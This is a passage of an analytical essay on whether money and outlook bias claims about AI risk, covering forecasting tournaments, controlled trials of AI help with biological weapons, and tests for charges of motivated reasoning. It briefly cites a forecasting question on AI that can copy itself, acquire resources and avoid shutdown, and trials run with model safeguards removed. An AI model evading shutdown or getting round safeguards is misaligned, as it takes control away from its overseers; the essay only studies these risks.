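By 2017 Amodei worked at OpenAI, where the safety team was him and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to start. In a podcast interview that July he worried whether organisations would cooperate on safety as more of them joined in. He also hired Page Hedley, now of Guidelight, who presented OpenAI's executives with ideas for avoiding an arms race, including a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. As Hedley remembers it, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how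 the company could raise more money and win.

These records rule out the theory that Amodei invented the danger for Anthropic's benefit, but they are weaker evidence about how he has acted on his belief in the danger since. He sincerely feared an arms race in 2017 and now runs one of the companies in it. Critics such as Hendrycks suspect motivated reasoning in the step from "this is dangerous" to "so we should build it first, carefully". No record from 2013 could be used to test that suspicion, or to judge whether a particular model in 2026 deserves a rating of "low".

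The 2013 conversation is also evidence of a tie between Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, who took part in it years before they were colleagues at Anthropic, while he was still helping to build what became Open Philanthropy. The record therefore supports the defenders on timing, but it also supports the critics' point that the circle is small and long-standing.

Alexander doesn't apply his rule about early belief to everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind current AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe. LeCun isn't worried, and Alexander mentions in the same breath that he runs a $3 billion AI company. But LeCun was dismissing these fears well before he founded that company. If Amodei's early statements clear him of inventing his views for profit, LeCun's should do the same for him. (He did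 already work for Facebook, so his record is less clean than Amodei's in 2013.)

Alexander also describes Hinton as unaffiliated with a major AI company, but this has been true only since 2023, when Hinton resigned from Google to speak about the danger of AI. He is therefore a better example of someone who left such a company than of someone who never worked at one.

### People who gave up money

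Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. He started a nonprofit that warns about AI, and he puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off the political row of September 2026, left two months before his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions. Coxon had spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to TIME's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, he left because he had concluded that things were speeding up and weren't under control, not because of any single breakthrough.

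Sincerity is by far the simplest explanation for both decisions. They are hard to explain as ways of raising a company's share price, and a salary is a poor reason to give up millions. People who leave still have some interests, though, since a nonprofit that warns about AI needs donors who believe the warning, and public attention can be a reward.

A resignation, too, can show only that someone is sincere. Coxon left because of his judgement about speed and control, but most of his colleagues stayed, so other people with the same access judged differently. The people who left also disagree with one another. Hinton has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 50 percent. Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, once gave even odds of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term",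 as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Kokotajlo's estimate is 80 percent and the survey's median is 5 percent, so these estimates can't all be good.

A list of resignations is also a selected sample. Alexander says there have been dozens of such people, but someone who leaves an AI company because the danger seems overblown doesn't usually announce it, and wouldn't become famous for it. Someone would have to ask everyone who left to learn whether leaving frees people to express more worry or less.

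### A tournament between specialists and forecasters

Surveys can't show whether people disagree because they have different information or different worldviews. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, tried to separate these causes. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Participants forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, read one another's arguments, and could earn money for accuracy and for persuading others.

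Few experts or superforecasters changed their minds during months of argument, and the two groups stayed far apart. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, about eight times the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent.

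People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics. Funding from an AI company can't explain unusual worry about nuclear war, but a general outlook or a career spent studying catastrophes could.

The superforecasters are a problem for Alexander's claim that experts without a stake are just as concerned. They had no obvious stake and had heard the arguments, but they were much less concerned. They weren't AI experts, which might explain the difference, but then we again can't tell whether the specialists' concern comes from their knowledge or their outlook.

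Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent isn't small. Applied to 8 billion people, it comes to about 30 million expected deaths. It is also tens of thousands of times the probability at which, in the earlier example, extinction began to outrank a harm that kills a thousand people. The estimate would justify a good deal of research, but it gives much less support to stopping AI development altogether.

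### What would change their minds

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half of them concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned participants were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters. In this "adversarial collaboration", the two sides worked together to find out why they disagreed. They looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would shift their views of the risk by 2100.

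By the end of the collaboration, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. One of the best questions they found for narrowing this gap was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

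The organisers concluded that neither misunderstanding nor different expectations about the next few years explained much of the disagreement. Sceptics pointed to how rarely anything has threatened humanity as a whole and how slowly the world usually changes. The concerned group thought that machines more capable than people would make that history a poor guide. Much of the argument is about how soon a catastrophe might happen, as the two groups' forecasts were much closer over a thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group 40 percent, that AI would lead to extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. 80,000 Hours noted in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) that even some sceptics think there is a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale.

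Open Philanthropy paid for the collaboration, and its staff were among those who suggested the concerned participants. The full report also thanks Karnofsky for comments. Open Philanthropy's money also funded the work that produced the 0.12 percent estimate, which the institute published, and this counts against the suspicion that funders pay for alarming results. The funder's influence on who took part matters more. The 20 percent estimate is the view of eleven specialists, several of whom were recommended by people who already shared their concern, so it doesn't represent AI experts in general.

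The table shows how far estimates vary with the group, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison.

| Group | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI specialists in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
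| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Audience at the Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment, if AI development is unimpeded | 40–60% |

### How the forecasts have fared

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated AI, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

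| What happened | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

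The specialists were certainly less wrong about how quickly AI would improve, but that doesn't show they were right about the risk. Sceptics who discounted the risk because they expected slow progress should now take it more seriously.

But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, partly because the specialists did worse on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and it actually cost $7.50. The specialists also expected about 60 times as much carbon dioxide to be captured from the air as actually was, compared with 32 times for the superforecasters. The climate experts were different people from the AI experts, so this doesn't show that one set of people was biased. Still, specialists in both fields expected faster progress than superforecasters did, which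 made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where progress was about to speed up, but less accurate on climate technology, where it wasn't.

Accuracy on the short-term questions also had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so we can't yet use track records to judge whose estimate of extinction risk to trust.

The next large batch of answers is due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and specialists gave it 9 percent. METR or a similar body will judge the collaboration's question about AI that can copy itself. A sceptic who distrusts the AI safety community may not accept either ruling.

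## A case in detail: experiments on AI and biological weapons

Several teams have run experiments on whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They gave AI to some participants, withheld it from others and compared how well the two groups did. Researchers call the difference uplift. The experiments had different sponsors and different results, so they offer a rare chance to see whether money and outlook influenced what researchers found. Most came after one funder was publicly accused of paying for the conclusion it wanted.

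### The accusation of 2023

An anonymous blogger, 1a3orn (2023), made the accusation in *Propaganda or science*. A policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI had argued that some powerful models would be too dangerous to release for anyone to download, and 1a3orn traced the sources it cited on biological weapons. Some were statements by AI companies whose data outsiders couldn't see. Others led back to one classroom exercise, in which students without scientific training asked chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic and got worrying answers.

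No group of students looked for the same information with a search engine. The exercise would have produced the same worrying answers even if searching worked just as well, so it couldn't show that chatbots added to the danger. A newer paper on Meta's Llama 2 model also lacked this comparison. 1a3orn also complained that the sources hardly considered whether a lack of information, rather than of materials or equipment, stopped people from making weapons.

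Open Philanthropy had given about $1.4 million to SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that employed two of the classroom exercise's authors, and at least $9 million to two policy groups that cited the exercise. 1a3orn suggested that either the funder sincerely wanted to know the answer and the researchers overlooked the comparison group, or the funder "got what they paid for and what they wanted".

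The criticism of the science held up well. An author of the Llama 2 paper conceded that, without a search group, it didn't show that current models raised the risk, but said its main point was about future models. The policy paper also stated in a footnote that it did not claim existing models were already too risky. 1a3orn answered that the paper recommended policies for the present even though the dangers it claimed were from models in the indefinite future.

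A SecureBio employee replied that people in the field hold back some of their evidence because publishing it could help an attacker. That may be true, but readers then have to trust a conclusion they can't check, and the employee admitted that a researcher who misreads a secret example is still wrong. Readers couldn't check Anthropic's evidence either. The company declined to say more about its own experiments, according to Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

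The funding explanation held up less well. A researcher at another organisation that Open Philanthropy funded could remember the funder asking for only one project in a year and a half. Commenters pointed out that Open Philanthropy had paid for research arguing that AI contributes little to biological risk. It had also funded the institute behind a paper that 1a3orn cited with approval, which argued that developing a working weapon is much harder than learning how. These examples show that the funder's money didn't always produce the same result. They don't rule out a selection effect, since a funder can support a few sceptics and still mostly choose people who already fear the risk.

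Some effective altruists took the accusation seriously. In the forum discussion *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, one commenter wrote that if Open Philanthropy was funding low-quality science, whether through poor oversight or on purpose, the movement shouldn't support it.

### Adding a search group

Two studies in January 2024 included the missing comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams at the research institute RAND played terrorists planning a hypothetical attack. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) explains that some teams had only the internet, while others also had a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. The study found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were, and RAND concluded that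 existing models "did not measurably change the risk".

A commenter on 1a3orn's post called RAND's work on this topic "EA-associated", meaning tied to effective altruism, but that label is weak evidence of who paid for the study. If Open Philanthropy did, the result undercut the funder's own fears. The movement's response is easier to document. *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs* was written by someone who had shared earlier, more alarming claims in the effective altruism newsletter, and so thought it important to publicise this "negative result".

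OpenAI published its own study a few days later. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, gave them all the internet and half of them GPT-4 as well, and graded their written answers on a ten-point scale. GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students. These gains weren't statistically significant, and an academic review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describes them as mild at most.

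Both studies provided limited evidence. RAND's study had only 15 groups of three, and its participants used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to answer. Its result may therefore reflect the models' safeguards as well as their knowledge. Matthew Walsh (2024) argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that both reports were more useful as guides to designing better studies than as definitive findings.

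### Company trials and small pilots

For the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) found no such trial at six other companies, including OpenAI, although OpenAI had tested GPT-4 in 2024.

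*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift but used extremely small groups. In groups that small, one unusually able participant can noticeably change the average.

Kevin Esvelt co-authored both experimental papers that 1a3orn had criticized for lacking a search group. In 2025 he ran a small controlled study that asked trained biologists to predict the consequences of an unfamiliar biological hazard. Those with AI did slightly worse than those without, partly because it misled them, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. His decision to publish this result suggests that he wasn't looking only for alarming ones.

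*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) was the first of these studies to report real laboratory work. Los Alamos National Laboratory ran and paid for the study, and OpenAI provided access to ChatGPT. Ten Los Alamos employees with no laboratory experience tried to make harmless bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five people with ChatGPT succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

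### Computer tasks and laboratory work in 2026

Two larger studies appeared in February 2026 and seemed to contradict each other. In the first, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with AI got about 17 percent right, compared with 5 percent for those with only the internet. Zhang and colleagues describe the AI group as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and the group's accuracy was about 3.4 times as high.

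The novices with AI also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them.

The second study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested novices in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that model parts of making a virus, using materials chosen for safety. The researchers had registered their main outcome in advance, and the scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6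 percent).

Experts had expected 27 percent and superforecasters 12 percent. Both groups overestimated how many novices would succeed and how much AI would help. The researchers had also planned for a large effect, so the trial was too small to detect a modest one. If AI raised the completion rate by 40 percent, from 6.6 to 9.2 percent, a trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting that increase, by a standard calculation.

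Other results were slightly better for people with AI. They did better on four of the five individual tasks, and 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. Among people who attended nearly every session, that gap was statistically significant. The researchers couldn't make this their headline result because they had registered a different main outcome, much as in the heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied.

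The study was funded by the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI companies), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board, which authorised publication after considering whether it could help an attacker. Staff at six AI companies helped with the study's design and operations. The paper nevertheless declares no competing interests. These ties gave the sponsors a chance to influence the study, but its main result was not alarming enough to suit a funder who wanted to raise concern, and it was too imprecise to prove the models safe.

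### Experts, and explanations for the null result

Companies have since tested people with more training. In a trial with Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates did about twice as well on a written virology task with the model as without it. Anthropic listed two more human trials in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one comparison, experts with AI averaged 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.37 for experts with only the internet. But according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the card, none of the plans in the catastrophe trial was both much improved by the model and realistic enough to carry out.

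All of these experts wrote answers or plans. There still seem to be no controlled trials of experienced biologists working in a laboratory, even though experts could use AI better than novices because they would know what to ask and could spot mistakes. A commenter on *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a forum response to the laboratory trial, suggested randomly assigning about 100 experts, which should balance out most differences in their skill.

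SecureBio has since argued that the laboratory result is less reassuring than it looks. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues against relying on novices' lack of practical skill, or tacit knowledge, as a safeguard, because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the trial's transcripts. They found that the AI had often given wrong advice and that 2026 models give better advice.

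This explanation is plausible, and a new trial could test it. Until then, better advice shows only that one obstacle has shrunk. People who fear biological misuse have an obvious motive to explain away a null result, and those who want fewer restrictions have a motive to treat a small trial of 2025 models as conclusive.

### Why the answers differ

The table summarises the main studies that compared people using AI with people using only the internet.

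| Run by | Participants | Task | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams of three | Written plans | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 experts and 50 students | Written answers | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Groups of 8 to 10 | Written plans | Notable gain |
| Los Alamos, 2025 | 10 novices | Laboratory work | Slight gain, too few people to tell |
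| Scale AI and SecureBio, 2026 | 57 novices | Computer tasks | 17 percent correct, against 5 percent |
| Active Site, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory work | 5.2 percent finished, against 6.6 percent |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Biologists with doctorates | Written plans and protocols | Higher scores, but no workable catastrophe plan |

Chan and colleagues warn against comparing the size of these effects directly, because the studies measured different things. The models also improved over the period of the studies. But the two studies from February 2026 both tested novices with AI models from the same three companies and about the same period. The one with computer tasks found a large gain, while the one with laboratory work did not. The kind of task is therefore a more likely explanation for this difference than the sponsor. An AI model can answer a written question for a novice, but the novice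 has to do the laboratory work by hand. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The resources given to the comparison group matter almost as much. On one of their tasks, Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key scientific paper, and AI's advantage disappeared. People with AI scored 53 percent and those without it 58 percent, although an error in the instructions also affected that task. AI may have helped on other tasks mainly by finding the right source. Anthropic argues that AI can do more than a search engine because it can sort through contradictory information and help when something goes wrong. Testing that claim requires a comparison group that uses a search engine.

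A task can also be too easy or too hard to reveal any effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues found that most people in their comparison group eventually finished, which left AI little room to help. They recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. But in the larger trial, hardly anyone could complete the core tasks even with AI. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran that trial, acknowledges in its account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

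Researchers and companies must also decide how much help is enough to matter. In the laboratory trial, AI multiplied the estimated chance of success on the core tasks by 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no proof of danger but didn't rule out a doubling of the chance of success, so people who require proof of danger before acting and people who require proof of safety can both correctly cite it.

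### Anthropic's precaution

Anthropic had to make this choice in May 2025. Its safety policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 drew on the trial with groups of 8 to 10, expert testing and automated tests. The company couldn't rule out that the model could give that much help, so it released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards, though it hadn't shown that the model needed them.

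A critic who suspects exaggeration would say that Anthropic used a tiny trial to announce that its product might be dangerously capable, which attracted attention and encouraged regulation. A critic who suspects understatement would object that by citing "precaution," the company could release the model without deciding whether it had crossed the threshold for dangerous capability. That critic could add that the filters later failed to cover Anthropic's contractors for eleven months.

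A defender would reply that the company had written its rule beforehand and followed it when the evidence was unclear. Stricter safeguards cost money and can block legitimate biologists, so Anthropic had a commercial reason to call the trial inconclusive and keep the old ones. The decision also fits Douglas's account of inductive risk, since restricting a model unnecessarily would do far less harm than releasing a dangerous one. But Anthropic still launched the model, so following the rule cost it much less than a delay would have.

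The laboratory trial provides a partial check, because Opus 4 was one of the models its participants could use, without the filters meant to block dangerous requests. The trial found no large advantage for novices with access to the models. This suggests the danger was probably smaller than many people feared, but it doesn't show the precaution was a mistake. Anthropic's threshold also covers help with planning and obtaining a weapon, which the trial didn't test.

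By 2026 Anthropic was treating several models as having reached this lower threshold. It judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the higher one, which covers help with new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique of the next version, calls for new tests of the higher threshold, larger human trials and independent assessments. Anthropic could then rely less on its own judgement where the evidence is most ambiguous.

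### Funders and results

The studies don't fit the simple theory that sponsors get the results they want. In 2024, OpenAI reported a gain too small to be significant. This result suited its interest in selling GPT-4 but didn't fit the theory that companies exaggerate danger to attract attention. Anthropic reported notable gains that led to costly safeguards. AI companies and a biosecurity funder paid for the largest laboratory trial, which found no significant effect on its main outcome.

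Some of the same people contributed to both 2026 studies. Jasper Götting of SecureBio co-authored the one that found a large gain. He also sat on the committee that decided which participants in the laboratory trial had attended enough sessions to be included in one of the analyses. The committee did not know who had used AI. If these contributors' outlook were strong enough to determine results, it should have pushed both studies in the same direction.

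These findings are evidence against simple bias in the results, but not against bias in the choice of question. Participants in the laboratory trial spent a total of about 22,600 hours there, a very large effort in a field that seldom studies people. The sponsors chose to put that effort into studying biological misuse instead of, say, whether people become dependent on chatbots. That could be the right priority, since a pandemic could kill millions, but a null result can't show whether the sponsors chose well.

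Outlook could also influence which results lead to more research. Active Site plans to repeat its trial as models improve, which is reasonable because a result from 2025 may not apply to a model from 2026. But if every null result only led to another trial, no evidence could reduce the concern. Asking people for their forecasts before each trial helps prevent this. The forecasters in 2025 had predicted a gain of 15 percentage points, so it was clear that the result fell well short.

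## How to test a charge of motivated reasoning

After the 2023 accusation, researchers ran new experiments on biological weapons, and readers could compare the results with what the accusation implied. Most charges of bias are never tested this way. Someone finds a donor, a shareholding or a worldview behind a claim and dismisses the claim. Logicians call this the genetic fallacy, which means accepting or rejecting a claim only because of its source. But people who can't check a claim themselves have to consider its source, so a fair test has to allow for that.

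### Arguments and testimony

The writer C. S. Lewis named one version of the fallacy Bulverism in a 1941 essay, part of which Futility Closet (2023) reprints. A Bulverist assumes that his opponents are wrong and explains how they came to be so silly, instead of refuting them. Lewis's imaginary Ezekiel Bulver learns the habit at five, when he hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third and his mother answer, "Oh you say that because you are a man." The father was right about triangles, whatever his reasons for saying so. According to FEE, an American free-market foundation, Lewis's real examples were Freudians who attributed beliefs to a mother complex and Marxists who attributed them to class.

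Lewis advised finding the error before looking for its cause. If a man says he has a large bank balance, working through his accounts will show whether he is right, while studying his hopes won't.

That works as long as someone can see the accounts. If the man wants a loan but won't show them, the lender has only his word and should consider what he gains by giving it. The logic website Fallacy Files similarly distinguishes testimony from argument. Paying a celebrity to endorse a product can make the endorsement worthless, but an argument is no better or worse because someone profits from it.

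Readers of a risk report can judge for themselves whether a model's failure on some test is a good reason to call it safe, but they have to take the company's word that its staff ran the test properly and didn't leave out a worse result.

In *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, the philosopher Hitchcock denies that alleging bias is a fallacy, because people who do it usually mean only that a claim needs careful checking. One of his examples is a climate scientist who told an audience that nearly all critics of climate predictions had backers with much to lose. The scientist first answered Hitchcock with a much stronger charge, that the critics "are not motivated by a scientific interest in the truth", but agreed when Hitchcock suggested that the remark was a warning to scrutinise them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a case where the stronger inference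 would be wrong. Factory owners who publish studies showing that their pollution is within the law serve their own interests, but the studies may still be sound.

Hitchcock also defends pointing out that someone's conduct doesn't match their words. Critics often do this to Anthropic, which builds AI while warning that it could kill everyone. The mismatch obliges the company to explain itself, though it doesn't show that the warning is false. Anthropic's explanation is that a less careful rival would otherwise develop the technology first, and critics can judge that argument.

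### How far to trust an interested source

A likelihood ratio measures how much a statement should change the beliefs of someone who can't check it. It is the probability that the source would make the statement if it were true, divided by the probability that the source would make it if it were false. Multiplying the person's initial odds that the statement is true by this ratio gives the new odds.

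Suppose a reader thinks the risk from a new model is equally likely to be low or high. The developer, which would lose money by admitting danger, has a 0.95 probability of saying the risk is low if it is low, and 0.6 if it is high. The first probability is about 1.6 times the second, so the developer's statement should raise the reader's belief that the risk is low from 50 to about 61 percent. For an independent body with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the ratio is 9, and the same statement should raise the belief from 50 to 90 percent. The developer's statement is therefore evidence of low risk, but much weaker evidence than the independent body's.

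| Who speaks | Statement | Probability if true | Probability if false | Belief in the statement, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company that loses by raising alarm | Risk is low | 0.95 | 0.6 | 61% |
| Independent body | Risk is low | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Company that loses by raising alarm | Risk is high | 0.4 | 0.05 | 89% |
| Company that gains by raising alarm | Risk is high | 0.5 | 0.3 | 63% |

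The same company's warnings deserve far more trust than its reassurances. If it always says either "risk is high" or "risk is low", it says "risk is high" with probability 0.4 when the risk is high and 0.05 when it is low. Its warning then raises belief in high risk to about 89 percent, almost as far as the independent body's could. But if alarm attracts investors, the company might say "risk is high" with probability 0.5 when the risk is high and 0.3 when it is low, and its warning would raise belief only to about 63 percent. For a reader who started at 10 percent, the two results would be 47 and 16 percent.

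Many arguments about AI companies' warnings are disagreements about which of the last two rows applies. Alexander assumes that alarm hurts the companies, while the critics who call it advertising assume that it helps them. This has to be settled before a warning can be called a statement against interest. Relevant evidence includes whether the warning delayed a release, required expensive safeguards or drove customers away, and whether the rules that followed bound rivals more tightly than the company itself. The answer can differ between statements, even within one company. An essay on the power of future AI may help to sell shares, but an admission that a safety filter was off for eleven months probably would not.

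A reader who can't tell which incentive the company has can average over them. If each is equally likely, the company says "risk is high" with probability 0.45 when that is true and 0.175 when it is false, so the warning raises the reader's belief that risk is high to 72 percent. This is lower than 76, the midpoint of 89 and 63, because the warning is also evidence about the company's incentive. Companies that profit from alarm warn more often, so a warning raises the probability that this company is one of them from 50 to 64 percent.

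All these probabilities are invented. Real ones would have to come from cases in which outsiders later learned the truth, and there are few such cases for AI companies.

### Six tests

The following tests apply to accusations against a company, a donor, an evaluator or a critic. Anyone who accepts a test when it helps their side has to accept it when it doesn't.

Critics who accuse a company of motivated reasoning should say which way they expect its reports to be biased before they read them. Suppose an honest company would publish an alarming report 30 percent of the time and a reassuring one 70 percent of the time. A critic who thinks a biased company would publish an alarming report 60 percent of the time must also think it would publish a reassuring one only 40 percent of the time. An alarming report then doubles the odds of bias, but a reassuring one cuts them by more than 40 percent.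 The critic can't count both reports as evidence of bias, because the biased company's probabilities would have to add up to more than 100 percent. If the critic thinks a biased company would publish the same mix as an honest one, neither report is evidence for or against bias. Critics can still accuse a company of bias in both directions if they say beforehand which kinds of document will be too alarming and which too reassuring.

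Critics who allege motivated reasoning should also name the stage at which the bias entered, such as the choice of question, the design of the test, the reading of the results or the summary, so that others know what to check. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) calls some outside evaluations of AI companies "clearly captured", but the evidence it lists is a set of ties. For example, Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and then worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI among others. Disclosing that would be reasonable, but Bak-Coleman doesn't identify a finding that came out wrong in either direction.

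A third test compares people who have different incentives but use the same method, ideally on the same model and the same danger. If a company's staff and its critics read the same data and reach different conclusions, money or outlook may be the reason. People with different employers can also belong to the same community, so the best comparison would include someone who shares neither the company's interests nor its critics' fears.

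Findings that hurt the funder count against a charge of motivated reasoning, provided someone decided beforehand which findings would hurt. They count for more when the funder loses more. A donor with a hundred grantees loses little from one unwelcome paper, but a company that delays a profitable model because of its own test gives up profit during the delay. It also helps to know how many unwelcome findings were never published.

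Both sides should be able to say what result would have changed their minds. Critics of METR could say what it would have to publish for them to accept that it was independent, and its defenders could say what pattern would persuade them that it wasn't. Companies face a version of this test when they revise their own warning thresholds. Anthropic's August 2026 report, for example, has sections on updated thresholds for automated research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A revised threshold may be an improvement, but a reader should ask whether the company already knew how close its models were to the threshold when it made the change.

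Finally, accusers have ties too. In *Why smart people make weak arguments*, May argues that people whose livelihoods AI threatens, including academics and freelance writers, have lowered their standards for arguments against it. Such a motive reduces the weight of a critic's unsupported word but doesn't weaken the critic's arguments. It is best to look for motives last. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious bias can make an irrelevant personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. Someone who reads a study's methods before looking up its funder at least forms a first judgement that the funder's name can't have affected.

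### A charge of exaggeration

Bass's post is a convenient case because it describes a mechanism, a loop in which rising Anthropic shares fund louder warnings, "independent of objective facts". The claims about who owns the shares and how far METR depends on them are unverified, but for this test we can assume both are true.

The main problem with Bass's charge is that it doesn't specify the direction of METR's bias. Bass expects too much alarm from journalists whom the Tarbell Center supports and too much leniency from METR, which would be acceptable if each prediction applied only to its own group. But Bass also says that groups like METR generate hype for Anthropic's models, so METR could serve its alleged paymaster by finding the models either dangerous or safe. It could have been protecting Anthropic's shares when it agreed in May that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, and promoting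 them when it reported in November that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. No review that METR is likely to write would count against this version of the charge.

Bass argues that funding has its influence when funders decide whom to support, and a selection effect there is plausible. But Bass gives no example of an article or assessment that the money made worse.

The evidence from people with different incentives is mixed. Academics in the AI Impacts survey were also worried, and most of them presumably get no money from this foundation, but the superforecasters were much less worried than the specialists. Neither result tests Bass's claim about volume, because a donor can bring more attention to a sincere belief without having created it.

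A better comparison would be between articles by journalists whom Tarbell supports and articles by their colleagues at the same publications about the same events. Readers who didn't know which journalists had Tarbell's support would rate how alarming and how accurate each article was. If Bass is right, the supported journalists' articles should be more alarming and less accurate. If they were more alarming but equally accurate, the funding would be drawing attention to real dangers.

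Share prices and AI abilities have risen together, so both Bass's theory and the theory of honest concern predict more warnings. The two theories could be tested against each other if Anthropic's shares fell for a long period while its models kept improving. Bass should then expect fewer warnings, perhaps after a delay while grants ran out, and the defenders should expect more.

METR has published findings that look damaging to Anthropic, including doubts about the company's warning threshold that it published two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. These findings count against the claim of leniency, unless Bass reclassifies them as hype. Anyone who makes this charge should say whether they own AI shares or work for people who would lose from regulation. But the argument fails because of what it predicts, so even a large undisclosed holding would make it neither stronger nor weaker.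 One donor's money may still have made some warnings louder, but nobody has tested that narrower claim.

### A charge of understatement

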